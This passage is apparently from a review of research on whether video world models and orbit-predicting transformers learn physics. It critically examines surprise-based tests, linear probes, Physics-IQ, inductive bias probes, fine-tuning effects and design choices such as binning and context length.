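| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main-set scores favor the models because Bordes and colleagues report the best of about a dozen runs for most models. People also had the harder task of judging single clips.

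V-JEPA's 98% score therefore doesn't carry over to complex scenes, though the reason is less clear. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory contributes to the drop. If so, the networks may have learned the physical principle but be unable to keep track of the hidden objects. Moving cameras don't explain the drop, because the models were also near chance with fixed ones.

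The language models in the table are from 2025 and have newer successors, but a more recent result for V-JEPA 2 is similar. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the representations of the largest V-JEPA 2 model. On new scenes, the classifiers separated possible from impossible clips with 57.9% accuracy. The same method gave 49.2% for VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics.

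### Where the information arises inside the encoder

A surprise score can be low because a network lacks the relevant information or because its prediction error doesn't reflect information it has. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looked for the information directly by fitting a linear probe to each layer of several frozen encoders to classify the easier IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to about 85–95% a third of the way through, and then declined towards the output. The rise came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the network.

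The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, although its surprise scores on IntPhys had been poor. So a pixel predictor can contain information that separates possible from impossible clips even if its prediction error is not reliably higher on the impossible ones. This weakens the earlier comparison as evidence that only prediction in representation space leads a network to encode intuitive physics. However, the probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples.

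Joseph and colleagues repeated the probing on other tasks to check whether many kinds of information become available at that depth. They found a similar rise for detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled, but not for classifying photographs, counting objects or recognising everyday actions. The shuffling result fits poorly with their name for this region, the "Physics Emergence Zone", because a network can detect a shuffled video without knowing any mechanics. The zone may combine information over time in a way that is useful for physics but not specific to it.

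They also made videos of a single ball with known motion. Probes could read its speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the zone onwards. When they blocked attention (which combines information from different patches in a transformer) between nearby moments within the zone, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is causal evidence about what the probes can read, but not about V-JEPA 2's own predictions.

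A physics simulator would use the same stored direction of motion for many purposes. Joseph and colleagues therefore compared the parts of the activations that encode direction with those that separate possible from impossible clips. The overlap was 7–13%, no more than for random parts of the same size, and they conclude that the network has no compact, reusable physical variables. The overlap alone can't establish this, because a layer could use direction to compute whether an event is possible and store the result elsewhere in its activations. Their second argument is that setting the encoded direction to a chosen value required changes along dozens of dimensions at once.

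### Other causes of prediction error

An encoder's prediction error may respond mainly to something other than physics, even if the encoder contains physical information. Hristov and colleagues tested this with simulated clips of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In one continuation the sphere stops at platform height, which is possible only if the platform is there. In the other it keeps falling, which is possible only over the gap. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings, so its average error was lower when the sphere fell through the platform than when it correctly stopped there.

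A network that always predicted that a falling object would keep falling, whatever lay below it, would produce this pattern. It would pass a test of gravity over the gap and fail a test of solidity on the platform, much as V-JEPA did on GRASP. Hristov and colleagues also classified clips as impossible when the error exceeded a fixed threshold. This method correctly classified 80.7% of clips over gaps but only 27.1% on platforms, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of all physically possible clips.

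Appearance also affects prediction error. On another set of videos, replacing a clip with copies of one of its frames usually raised the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that surprise rose when objects teleported in three small simulated environments. When Hristov and colleagues tested the same kind of network, its error also rose with colour changes that didn't alter the physical state. These networks do respond to teleportation, but a high error alone doesn't show whether an impossible event or a change in appearance caused it.

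Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in the conference poster *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that a teleporting object also breaks the ordinary statistics of visual motion. They flipped or reversed benchmark videos to change the physics while preserving those statistics. A video mirrored left to right still obeys the same mechanics, but in an upside-down video objects fall upward. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and time-reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA's scores had been highest, its surprise rose only for the mirrored videos, which nothing in mechanics explains. Time reversal is a weaker control than turning the video upside down, because a frictionless throw played backwards still obeys Newton's laws.

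### Surprise where the violation is visible

Standard scores average the error over the whole frame, so a network can judge a pair of clips correctly for reasons unrelated to the impossible event. To record when and where each violation becomes visible, Xu and Cai marked the first frame in which the object differs between the two clips and the pixels where its outlines differ. They then compared surprise in that region with surprise over the whole frame.

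An early version of a small V-JEPA, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, was tested on 150 Physical Concepts pairs. The local and global scores gave different results on 43 of them (28.7%). Only the local score was correct on 24 of these, and only the global score on the other 19. But with either score, the network was right on fewer than half of the 150 pairs, so much of the disagreement could be noise.

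A V-JEPA trained on a different set of children's recordings scored about 80% on continuity when surprise was measured globally, but only 54% when it was measured locally, in the region of the violation. Most of its apparent success therefore came from outside that region. The large V-JEPA trained on two million videos scored about 68% globally and 73% locally, which makes its result more credible. All four networks that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% on inertia by both measures.

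Surprise elsewhere in the frame can still be relevant, however. The encoder combines information from all patches, so an impossible event can change the representation of a distant patch. If the two clips are identical outside the marked region, any difference in surprise there must come from the violation. A local score is therefore a useful check on a global one, but it may miss part of the network's response.

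### Physics-IQ and generated videos

The tests so far measure how a network responds to an existing clip, but a video generator has to produce the outcome itself. *LikePhys* (2025) explains that it is unclear how to adapt the surprise test to generators that start from text, because many can't take opening frames as input and they aren't built to tell possible clips from impossible ones. Comparing their output with real footage avoids this problem.

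In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments on subjects such as falling dominoes, fluids, shadows and magnets. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing the 396 eight-second videos in their benchmark, Physics-IQ. A video model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

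Four measures compare the model's video with the real one. The first is the overlap between the areas where something moves, and the second also requires the movement to happen at the right time. The third accounts for the amount of movement, and the fourth is the squared difference between pixels. The combined score is scaled so that a second real take of the same experiment would get 100%. The best of the eight model versions tested got 29.5%.

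Motamed and colleagues found no relationship between physical understanding and visual realism. Common measures of realism compare the overall features of generated and real videos, and don't penalise a realistic clip in which the wrong thing happens. The study tested only eight model versions, so it can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it shows that a realistic video is poor evidence of correct physics.

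The benchmark has also had measurement problems. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) examined the 198 test videos and found unclear prompts in 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected both and gave every sample equal weight. The agreement between the old and new rankings of six generators was 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Small differences between the original scores therefore mean little.

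*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports corrected scores of 29 to 45 out of 100 for its own fine-tuned generators. One generator's score rose from 36.0 to 43.6 with more detailed prompts. The physics it had learned had not changed, so the score also depends on how well the prompt describes the experiment.

Physics-IQ is harder than a surprise test because the generator must produce the right movement at the right place and time. But it still compares videos and doesn't directly test whether the generator has learned physical laws, so a generator could lose points for changing an object's colour or for starting a physically correct motion slightly late.

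### How little a correct surprise requires

A correct surprise score requires only that a network's prediction be closer to the possible outcome than to the impossible one, which is a loose requirement. Suppose a network predicts that a dropped ball accelerates downwards at a rate a, while the true rate is g = 9.8 m/s². After t seconds, its prediction is wrong by ½|a − g|t² in the possible clip, where the ball falls, and by ½at² in an impossible clip where the ball hangs in the air. The impossible clip has the larger error whenever a is greater than g/2, so a network can underestimate the acceleration by almost half and still score correctly.

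The network therefore passes whether it predicts an acceleration of 6 m/s² or 20 m/s². If the impossible clip instead shows the ball accelerating upwards at g, any predicted downward acceleration passes. The test can establish the direction of the predicted fall and a rough minimum for its acceleration, but not whether the network has learned the value of g.

Permanence, continuity and solidity constrain the law even less. Objects would still persist and move along unbroken paths if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so a network could meet these expectations perfectly and have the wrong force law. The tests can detect whether a network keeps track of objects at all, which it must do before it can apply any law to them in a video.

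Smaller violations would make the method more quantitative. If the ball in the impossible clip fell at 0.9g, the network would pass only if it predicted an acceleration above 0.95g, or about 9.3 m/s². The clip would also have to show the scale of the scene, because a nearby ball under weak gravity can move across the image exactly as a distant ball does under strong gravity.

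## Fine-tuning tests on planetary orbits

A more demanding test than surprise is whether the network can predict the force itself. A network trained on positions has no output for force, so the tester fine-tunes it on some labelled examples and then checks how it generalizes to other cases. Keyon Vafa and colleagues built a general method on this idea, called the inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it changes the network's weights. In MIT's article about the work, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Newton's advance on Kepler was to offer ideas that "were able to generalize to new tasks". The probe tests for this ability.

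### Two scores for a finite set of states

The tester postulates a world model (a set of states and a map from inputs to states) and creates many small tasks. For each task, the tester randomly labels every state 0 or 1 and provides a few inputs with the labels of their states. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each task and records its outputs on new inputs. If the network generalises by state, two inputs that map to the same state should get the same output as each other in every task.

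Two scores measure this:

- Respecting state is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer.
- Distinguishing state is 1 minus the share of different-state pairs that get the same answer.

Suppose inputs a₁ and a₂ are in state A, inputs b₁ and b₂ are in state B, and the task labels A as 0 and B as 1. Here are four sets of answers a fine-tuned network might give.

| Answers for a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | Respecting | Distinguishing |
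|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the third row, a₁ and a₂ agree but b₁ and b₂ don't, so the first score is 1/2. Two of the four pairs from different states agree (a₁ with b₂, and a₂ with b₂), so the second score is 1 − 2/4. The second row shows why one score isn't enough, since a network that ignores its input gets a perfect first score.

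Random labelling gives A and B the same label in about half of the tasks, so even a perfect network would average only 1/2 on distinguishing. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that a perfect model gets 1 and an uninformative model gets 0.

### Continuous states and the oracle

Planets can be in infinitely many states, and two orbits are never in exactly the same one. The general version of the test therefore uses distances instead of "same" and "different". An oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as input and learns the same tasks, provides the standard for how far apart two predictions should be.

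Write m_D(x) for the network's prediction on input x after fine-tuning on task D. The distance between two inputs is

d(x, x′)² = average over tasks of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

and the same formula with the oracle's predictions gives the oracle's distance. The tester groups pairs of inputs by the oracle's distance and averages the network's distance in each group. If the network extends its examples by using the state, the two distances match and the points lie on a 45-degree line.

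The state of an orbit has six numbers: two masses, two components of relative position and two of relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks, each with 100 labelled examples, in which the output was a linear function of the state. For each task, they drew 50 random functions and kept the one that best preserved the ordering of distances between states. They compared predictions on 2,000 other inputs. A linear oracle and a very small neural network gave similar results.

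### The orbit experiment

The network was a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the units in which a transformer reads its input). Each system had one to ten planets, whose positions were recorded every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. The simulation ignored the planets' gravitational pull on one another. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and the network learned to predict the next bin.

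The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller after a hundred steps.

In the 100 tasks, however, the points were far from the 45-degree line. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states. It also often gave different predictions when the states were very similar.

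Vafa and colleagues then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a second test, they used about 10,000 simulated systems and had the network predict only the size of the force. They ran a symbolic regression on the predictions for five samples of test points, with the distance r and the two masses m₁ and m₂ as inputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The regression returned the following.

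| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. An oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar labelled states gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the labels and the search were good enough to find it.

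Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it builds a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because one fine-tuned network produced all the predictions. It computes a single function, which five incompatible formulas can't all describe. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for noise. It is safer to conclude that no short formula in distance and mass fits the network's predictions well.

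A small test also covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of one planet and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and most of their answers were poor. Within one system the force is a constant divided by r², so one labelled point is enough to determine the constant. But the models also had to write out hundreds of numbers, and a model could recognise the law and still get the arithmetic wrong. All three models now have successors.

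### Do positions determine a planet's mass?

The second force test has a problem. Dividing Newton's force by the planet's mass, m₁, gives the planet's acceleration, G m₂/r², where m₂ is the star's mass. This doesn't contain m₁, and accordingly the equation of motion that Liu and colleagues use for their simulated orbits contains only the star's mass. If the planets don't pull on one another or noticeably move the star, doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it and leaves every position unchanged.

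A network can work out the star's mass, m₂, from positions and times, because Kepler's third law gives G m₂ = 4π²a³/T², where a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the orbital period. No network can work out the planet's mass from the same data. The planet's mass varied by a factor of 10,000 across the simulated systems, and the oracle received it as an input.

Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system only r changes, so in principle these points supply the missing constant. But to benefit from them, the network would have to memorise a separate constant for each of a thousand systems, while the oracle could look for states with similar masses. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) attempts a fair comparison by fine-tuning planetary transformers on 25 force labels per orbit and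 including controls that all share the same velocities and masses.

The missing mass doesn't fully explain the network's wrong formulas. If the network had used Newton's law with an average planet mass, its predictions would have been proportional to m₂/r², and none of the five formulas resembles that. The missing mass doesn't matter in the first force test, because the researchers divided the forces on each planet by the largest one in its sequence. Both masses then cancel, leaving a force of size r_min²/r², where r_min is the closest distance to the sun.

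Vafa and colleagues trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses orbiting their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the distances give the ratio of the masses, and the period then gives their sum. The positions of both bodies therefore determine both masses in this variant, yet the recovered formula was F ∝ m₁/e^r.

### Lattices, Othello and the next move

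The finite version of the test helps explain what the networks do instead. Vafa and colleagues applied it to two systems with known states. In the first, an object on a line of two to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and the network receives only the moves. In the second, the network receives the moves of the board game Othello, and the state is the board. Scores on the line were high with few positions and fell as the number of positions increased. The table gives the transformer's scores, with an untrained transformer for comparison.

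| System | Training before the test | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with five positions | None | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line with five positions | Next move | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | None | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Next move | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The trained Othello network almost always chose a legal move, as its original task required. The researchers suspected that it grouped together different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. The transformer's distinguishing score was also lower for boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards with different legal moves (0.625).

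A network trained to predict the next state doesn't need to distinguish between states that have the same continuation. A planet's mass is an extreme case, since it never affects the next position. But this can't explain the network's failure on distance, which does affect the next position.

The Othello results also raise a doubt about the scores. Training left the transformer's respecting score unchanged and lowered its distinguishing score, but it made the network much better at learning real properties of the board. After fine-tuning to tell which player had more pieces, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores transfer better, and they report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three such tasks, but they don't give the signs. Calculating the correlations from their published figures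 for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with better combined scores transferred worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network. The direct test on forces doesn't depend on these scores, so it is better evidence about orbits.

### The case against fine-tuning as a measurement

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning overwrites the knowledge it is supposed to measure. Their alternative, PhyIP, keeps the network frozen and fits a single linear probe that predicts the physical quantity from the network's activations at every time step. They then run a symbolic regression on the probe's output.

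A repeat of the orbit experiment used a transformer of the same size and tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
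| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The contrast also held for the real solar system. For Jupiter, the fully fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun repelled the planet. The linear probe did well on most planets, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

Internò and colleagues then looked at what fine-tuning had changed. In the deeper half of the network, the weights had changed by about 10% and the activations had changed a lot. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and radius (the planet's distance from the star) each fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same.

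They blame the fine-tuning data. The stars varied across the pretraining systems, but the fine-tuning set, copied from the first force test, contained only stars of mass 1. They say this narrow data let the network discard the changing quantities and rely on constant ones.

This explanation doesn't account for the loss of radius. With a single star, the normalised force depends only on the planet's position, so radius is the last quantity the network should discard. Narrow data would make it safe to discard the star's mass, but the network kept it. The loss of speed is easier to understand, because force doesn't depend on it. The fall of 0.15 in the best single neuron is also small compared with the fall in force predictions from 0.91 to 0.05.

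A single star mass also cannot explain everything Vafa and colleagues found. Their second force test, which produced the nonsensical formulas, used thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

### How fair is the comparison?

The probe and the fine-tuned network differ in their training data as well as in whether the weights are frozen. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training the probe, drawn from the same varied distribution as the pretraining data, while the fully fine-tuned network learned from the narrow set. Part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore come from the labeled data. Training the probe on the narrow set, or fine-tuning on the probe's 10,000 trajectories, would separate the two effects.

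The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, also differs. Internò and colleagues list 0.001 for fine-tuning, which is five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose after comparing several, and twice the highest they tried. A higher rate would probably overwrite more of the network.

The probe's score is probably also somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the layer that did best on the same 50 test sets. More importantly, they don't report probing an untrained network. Their control on raw positions rules out a force that is linear in the input, but a random network also transforms its input nonlinearly, and a linear probe can exploit that. Untrained networks can give high correlations with energy, so the same check is needed for force.

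A mathematical argument in the paper also bears on how much a successful probe proves. Internò and colleagues consider networks that predict the next state by adding a displacement to the current one, and they derive a bound on the probe's error:

E‖Wh − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here h is the vector of activations, W is the probe, and Δs is the change in the physical quantity over one time step Δt. On the right, ε is the network's prediction error, K measures how strongly the quantity curves as a function of the state, Var(x) is the spread of states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. In the derivation, the predicted displacement is roughly linear in the activations, and the change in a smooth quantity is roughly linear in the displacement. A linear map from activations to Δs should therefore be accurate if the network predicts well and K is small.

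The bound is meant to justify the probe, but it also limits what the probe can show, because it applies to any accurate predictor of this form, including one that only fits curves. For a quantity with small K, a successful probe therefore adds little to the fact that the network predicts well. Success with gravitational force is more informative, because 1/r² curves sharply near the star and the bound allows large errors there.

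### The extra term in the recovered formula

Internò and colleagues report that their probe recovers the inverse-square law. The best formula from the symbolic regression was

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where the paper doesn't print what is inside the sine. They treat the sine as residual noise.

Any function of distance can be written as 0.1/r² plus a remainder, so the first term is meaningful only if the remainder is small. In the simulation's units, 0.1/r² is 0.1 at the Earth's distance from the sun and 0.001 at ten times that distance, while a sine can be as large as 1. The formula predicted new orbits with much lower error than the fine-tuned network's formula, but the latter was a very weak baseline.

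The two simpler candidates are less encouraging. One, 1/(1/r + 1.16), equals r/(1 + 1.16r), so the force grows with distance. The other, a set of nested sines, also increases with distance over the inner half of the simulated range. Only the most complex of the three formulas contains the inverse-square term, and it omits both masses. The planet's mass is expected to be missing because positions don't determine it, but the formula should include the star's mass.

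The correlation of 0.91 therefore supports Internò and colleagues' position more strongly than the formula does. It shows that a single fixed linear map can extract a good deal of information about the force from the activations.

### Energy in three simulated fluids

The same paper applies the method to networks trained to predict three simulated fluids: a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The probe estimates the total internal energy by applying the same few weights at every point in space and adding up the results.

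In the turbulent layer, the best network's probe had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.32, so the network seems to have done something useful. Symbolic regression gave an energy density of 1.48P, where P is the pressure, and the correct value is 1.5P.

But pressure was one of the network's inputs, and multiplying it by 1.5 and summing over the grid gives the current energy exactly, without the network. The raw-input control did badly because it had a separate weight for every number in the grid and only a few simulations to learn them from. A control with the same design as the probe would have been close to perfect, apart from the small change in energy over one time step. The result shows that the network preserved the pressure, which it needs for its predictions anyway.

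For the red supergiant, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is density and v is the gas's radial velocity. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of convection and note that it has the right units. But internal energy doesn't include the energy of bulk motion, so the term may be a statistical stand-in for something else, and it's impossible to tell which from the units alone.

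The paper's best argument comes from the supernova. All the networks predicted it badly, and the linear probe's correlation with energy stayed at about 0.2 or lower, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. The network hadn't learned the supernova's dynamics in pretraining, so it must have learned to compute the energy from the fine-tuning labels. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned result would have wrongly credited the pretraining. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same labels would reveal the mistake, because that network should do about as well.

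Fine-tuning gave misleading results in both studies, but in opposite directions. It made a model's information about orbits look absent, and it hid a model's failure on the supernova. It did little harm on the turbulent layer, where it gave a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the probe. Fine-tuning can therefore overwrite what a model has learned, but the risk depends on the data and the training settings and doesn't invalidate every fine-tuning test.

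### Containing the force and generalising by it

Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. Internò and colleagues claim that the network contains the force, in the sense that a simple map can recover it from the activations. Vafa and colleagues claim that the network doesn't generalise based on the Newtonian state when it learns something new from a few examples. They say their method tests how a model learns, not what its fixed representations encode.

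Both claims can be true. The transformer has 768 activations at each layer, so a linear map from them to one number has 769 adjustable values, including a constant. With only a hundred labels, infinitely many such maps fit perfectly. Some compute the force, while others compute quantities that happen to vary with it in those examples, and the learner's inductive bias determines which map it learns. Ten thousand labelled trajectories constrain the map much more tightly. The probe could then recover the force even if it is a weak signal in the activations that the network would never rely on when labels are scarce.

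Fine-tuning only the last layer raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.65. Because this leaves the deeper representations intact, overwriting probably explains a large part of the failure in the replication. If the last layer was trained on the same narrow labels, the remaining gap to 0.91 may reflect how hard it is to pick out the force from so few examples, though the probe also read from an earlier layer, which could account for some of the gap. Neither study tests whether changing the encoded force changes the predicted positions, so neither shows that the network uses the encoded force to predict orbits.

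An accurate orbit predictor could also contain the force without using Newton's law. The planet's acceleration is 4π²a³/(T²r²), so it can be calculated from the orbit's semi-major axis a, its period T and the planet's current distance r from its star. A network that continued ellipses would have all three. Liu and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a simplified version of the experiment. When their transformer could use a hundred past positions, linear probes recovered the axes of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues also think that splitting coordinates into bins contributed to the original failure.

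## Design choices that decide whether forces appear inside the network

Fine-tuning tests and probes both examine networks that are already trained. To find out why a network does or doesn't encode force, Liu and colleagues trained many small transformers on similar data, varied one design feature at a time, and checked how the predictions and activations changed. If the encoded quantities change while the data stay the same, the design feature is the likely cause.

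Comparisons between designs need repeated runs, because training results also depend on chance. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* reports that five training runs of one planetary transformer design, each with a different random seed, produced forecasts with squared errors ranging from 0.08 to 2.97. A difference between single runs of two designs may therefore have nothing to do with the designs.

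### Seven thousand unrelated bins

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues divides coordinates from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, roughly the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Neighbouring bins are 0.014 AU apart, but at first their embeddings are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the sun. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

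Liu and colleagues tested the released network by fitting a linear map from the embeddings to the bins' true coordinates. The fit had an R² of about 0.86. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they mapped a circular orbit this way, the four quadrants were recognisable, but positions within each quadrant were badly scrambled.

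Poor embeddings probably make force harder to learn, but they don't prevent it. Liu and colleagues call them a "deal breaker", because a network that can't work out distances can't compute a force of 1/r². But their test covers only the embeddings, and the full network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must separate nearby bins somewhere. Internò and colleagues also point out that they recovered force from a similar network with none of the design changes Liu and colleagues recommend.

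To find out what improves the map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional substitute for orbits. They varied the number of bins V from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens D from 6,400 to 102,400. The results closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error 1 − R² about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Keeping the error the same with twice as many bins therefore requires more than twice as much data. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers per bin.

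The formula fails at larger scales. It predicts an error of about 0.0000001 for 7,000 bins and the original experiment's 20 billion tokens, but the released network's error is 0.14. Part of the gap may come from the difference between orbits and sine waves. But the improvement slowed markedly even on sine waves when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped much more than adding data. Very coarse bins make the predictions imprecise, though, so an intermediate number of bins gave the best forecasts.

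### Continuous coordinates

A network that receives coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't need to learn the map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to error accumulation. Bins restrict every output to a finite set of positions, which limits how far a rollout can stray. Without that limit, small errors in Liu and colleagues' tests of continuous outputs often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity.

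They solved this by adding noise to the past positions during training, as builders of particle simulators had done. Their data consisted of elliptical orbits around a fixed sun, each with a half-length between 0.5 and 2 and recorded as 100 positions. The network received the first 50 positions and generated the rest. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave the best rollouts.

Liu and colleagues made the comparison fair by tuning the noise for continuous coordinates and the number of bins for binned ones. Continuous coordinates gave lower errors at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which would explain what Vafa and colleagues had found.

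### Two past positions or a hundred

The network still didn't encode force precisely. The remaining change concerned the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Under Newton's law, the planet's acceleration a depends only on where it is, so for a short time step Δt

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the last displacement in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is 1, a planet's horizontal coordinate could be 0.98007 at one step and 1 at the next, using Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2. A straight line would put the coordinate at 1.01993 one step later. Subtracting 0.04 for the sun's pull gives 0.97993, close to the true value of 0.98007. Two positions are enough because they give the current position and the velocity, and the acceleration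 comes from the law.

Two positions are enough to determine the next one only because the sun has the same mass in all these orbits. In the original experiment the stars' masses varied, so two positions were not enough. A third would give the recent acceleration, and from that the star's mass. The original data also mixed two time steps. Limiting the context to two positions would therefore not by itself fix the original network.

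Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse. These parameters were the lengths of its two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's point of closest approach. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Quantity | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters | 0.9 | 0.998 |

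They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Both networks encode both kinds of quantity fairly well, and intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results, so the difference is one of degree. But the long context leaves about 100 times as much of the variation in force unexplained.

The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions. A network that uses only two positions is very sensitive to errors in them. On the circular orbit above, an error of 0.01 in the earlier position, along the direction of motion, changes the implied velocity by 0.05. This changes the period of the implied orbit by about 15%, so the predicted position is soon wrong. A network that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out most of these errors.

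A developer who selected networks by forecast accuracy would therefore choose the one that encodes force less precisely. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu accepts that a world model need not know Newtonian physics. People predict the path of a thrown ball without integrating Newton's equations, and he considers extrapolating a curve just as accurate and far more efficient.

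Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces should have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be a good test, because it obeys the same force law even though its path is not an ellipse.

### Does the short-context network compute by force?

The probe results don't establish this. Rearranging the equation above gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt)] / Δt²

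The acceleration, which is the force per unit mass, is approximately a linear combination of three successive positions. On the circular orbit, this combination gives an acceleration of −0.9967 instead of −1. The short-context network receives two of the positions and outputs the third. If one layer represents all three linearly, a linear probe can recover the force almost perfectly, even if the network never used force to predict the next position.

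The long-context network also receives the latest two positions and outputs the next, so its lower score suggests a real difference in what the layers keep, or in how precisely they keep it. But the score only measures what a probe can read from the layers, and doesn't show how the network calculates the next position. Two positions also determine the whole ellipse when the sun's mass is fixed, so a network with a short context could still base its calculation on ellipses.

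The force may also be easy to obtain from the inputs. With one fixed sun, it depends only on the planet's current position, and the short-context network has little else to process. Liu and colleagues searched many places in each network and reported the best score for each quantity, but they give no scores for raw positions or an untrained network. The raw-position control of Internò and colleagues can't replace these missing scores, because it used different orbits and no untrained network.

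The researchers also chose which quantities to look for, and they acknowledge this limitation. If the network used a different intermediate quantity, neither set of probes would identify it.

A causal intervention could provide better evidence. If the network uses the encoded force, increasing it by a small amount should shift the predicted next position by 0.04 times that amount, in the same direction. The intervention would have to come in a layer before the next position can be decoded. In later layers, the probe's estimate of force could partly reflect the predicted position, so the intervention might just change that prediction directly.

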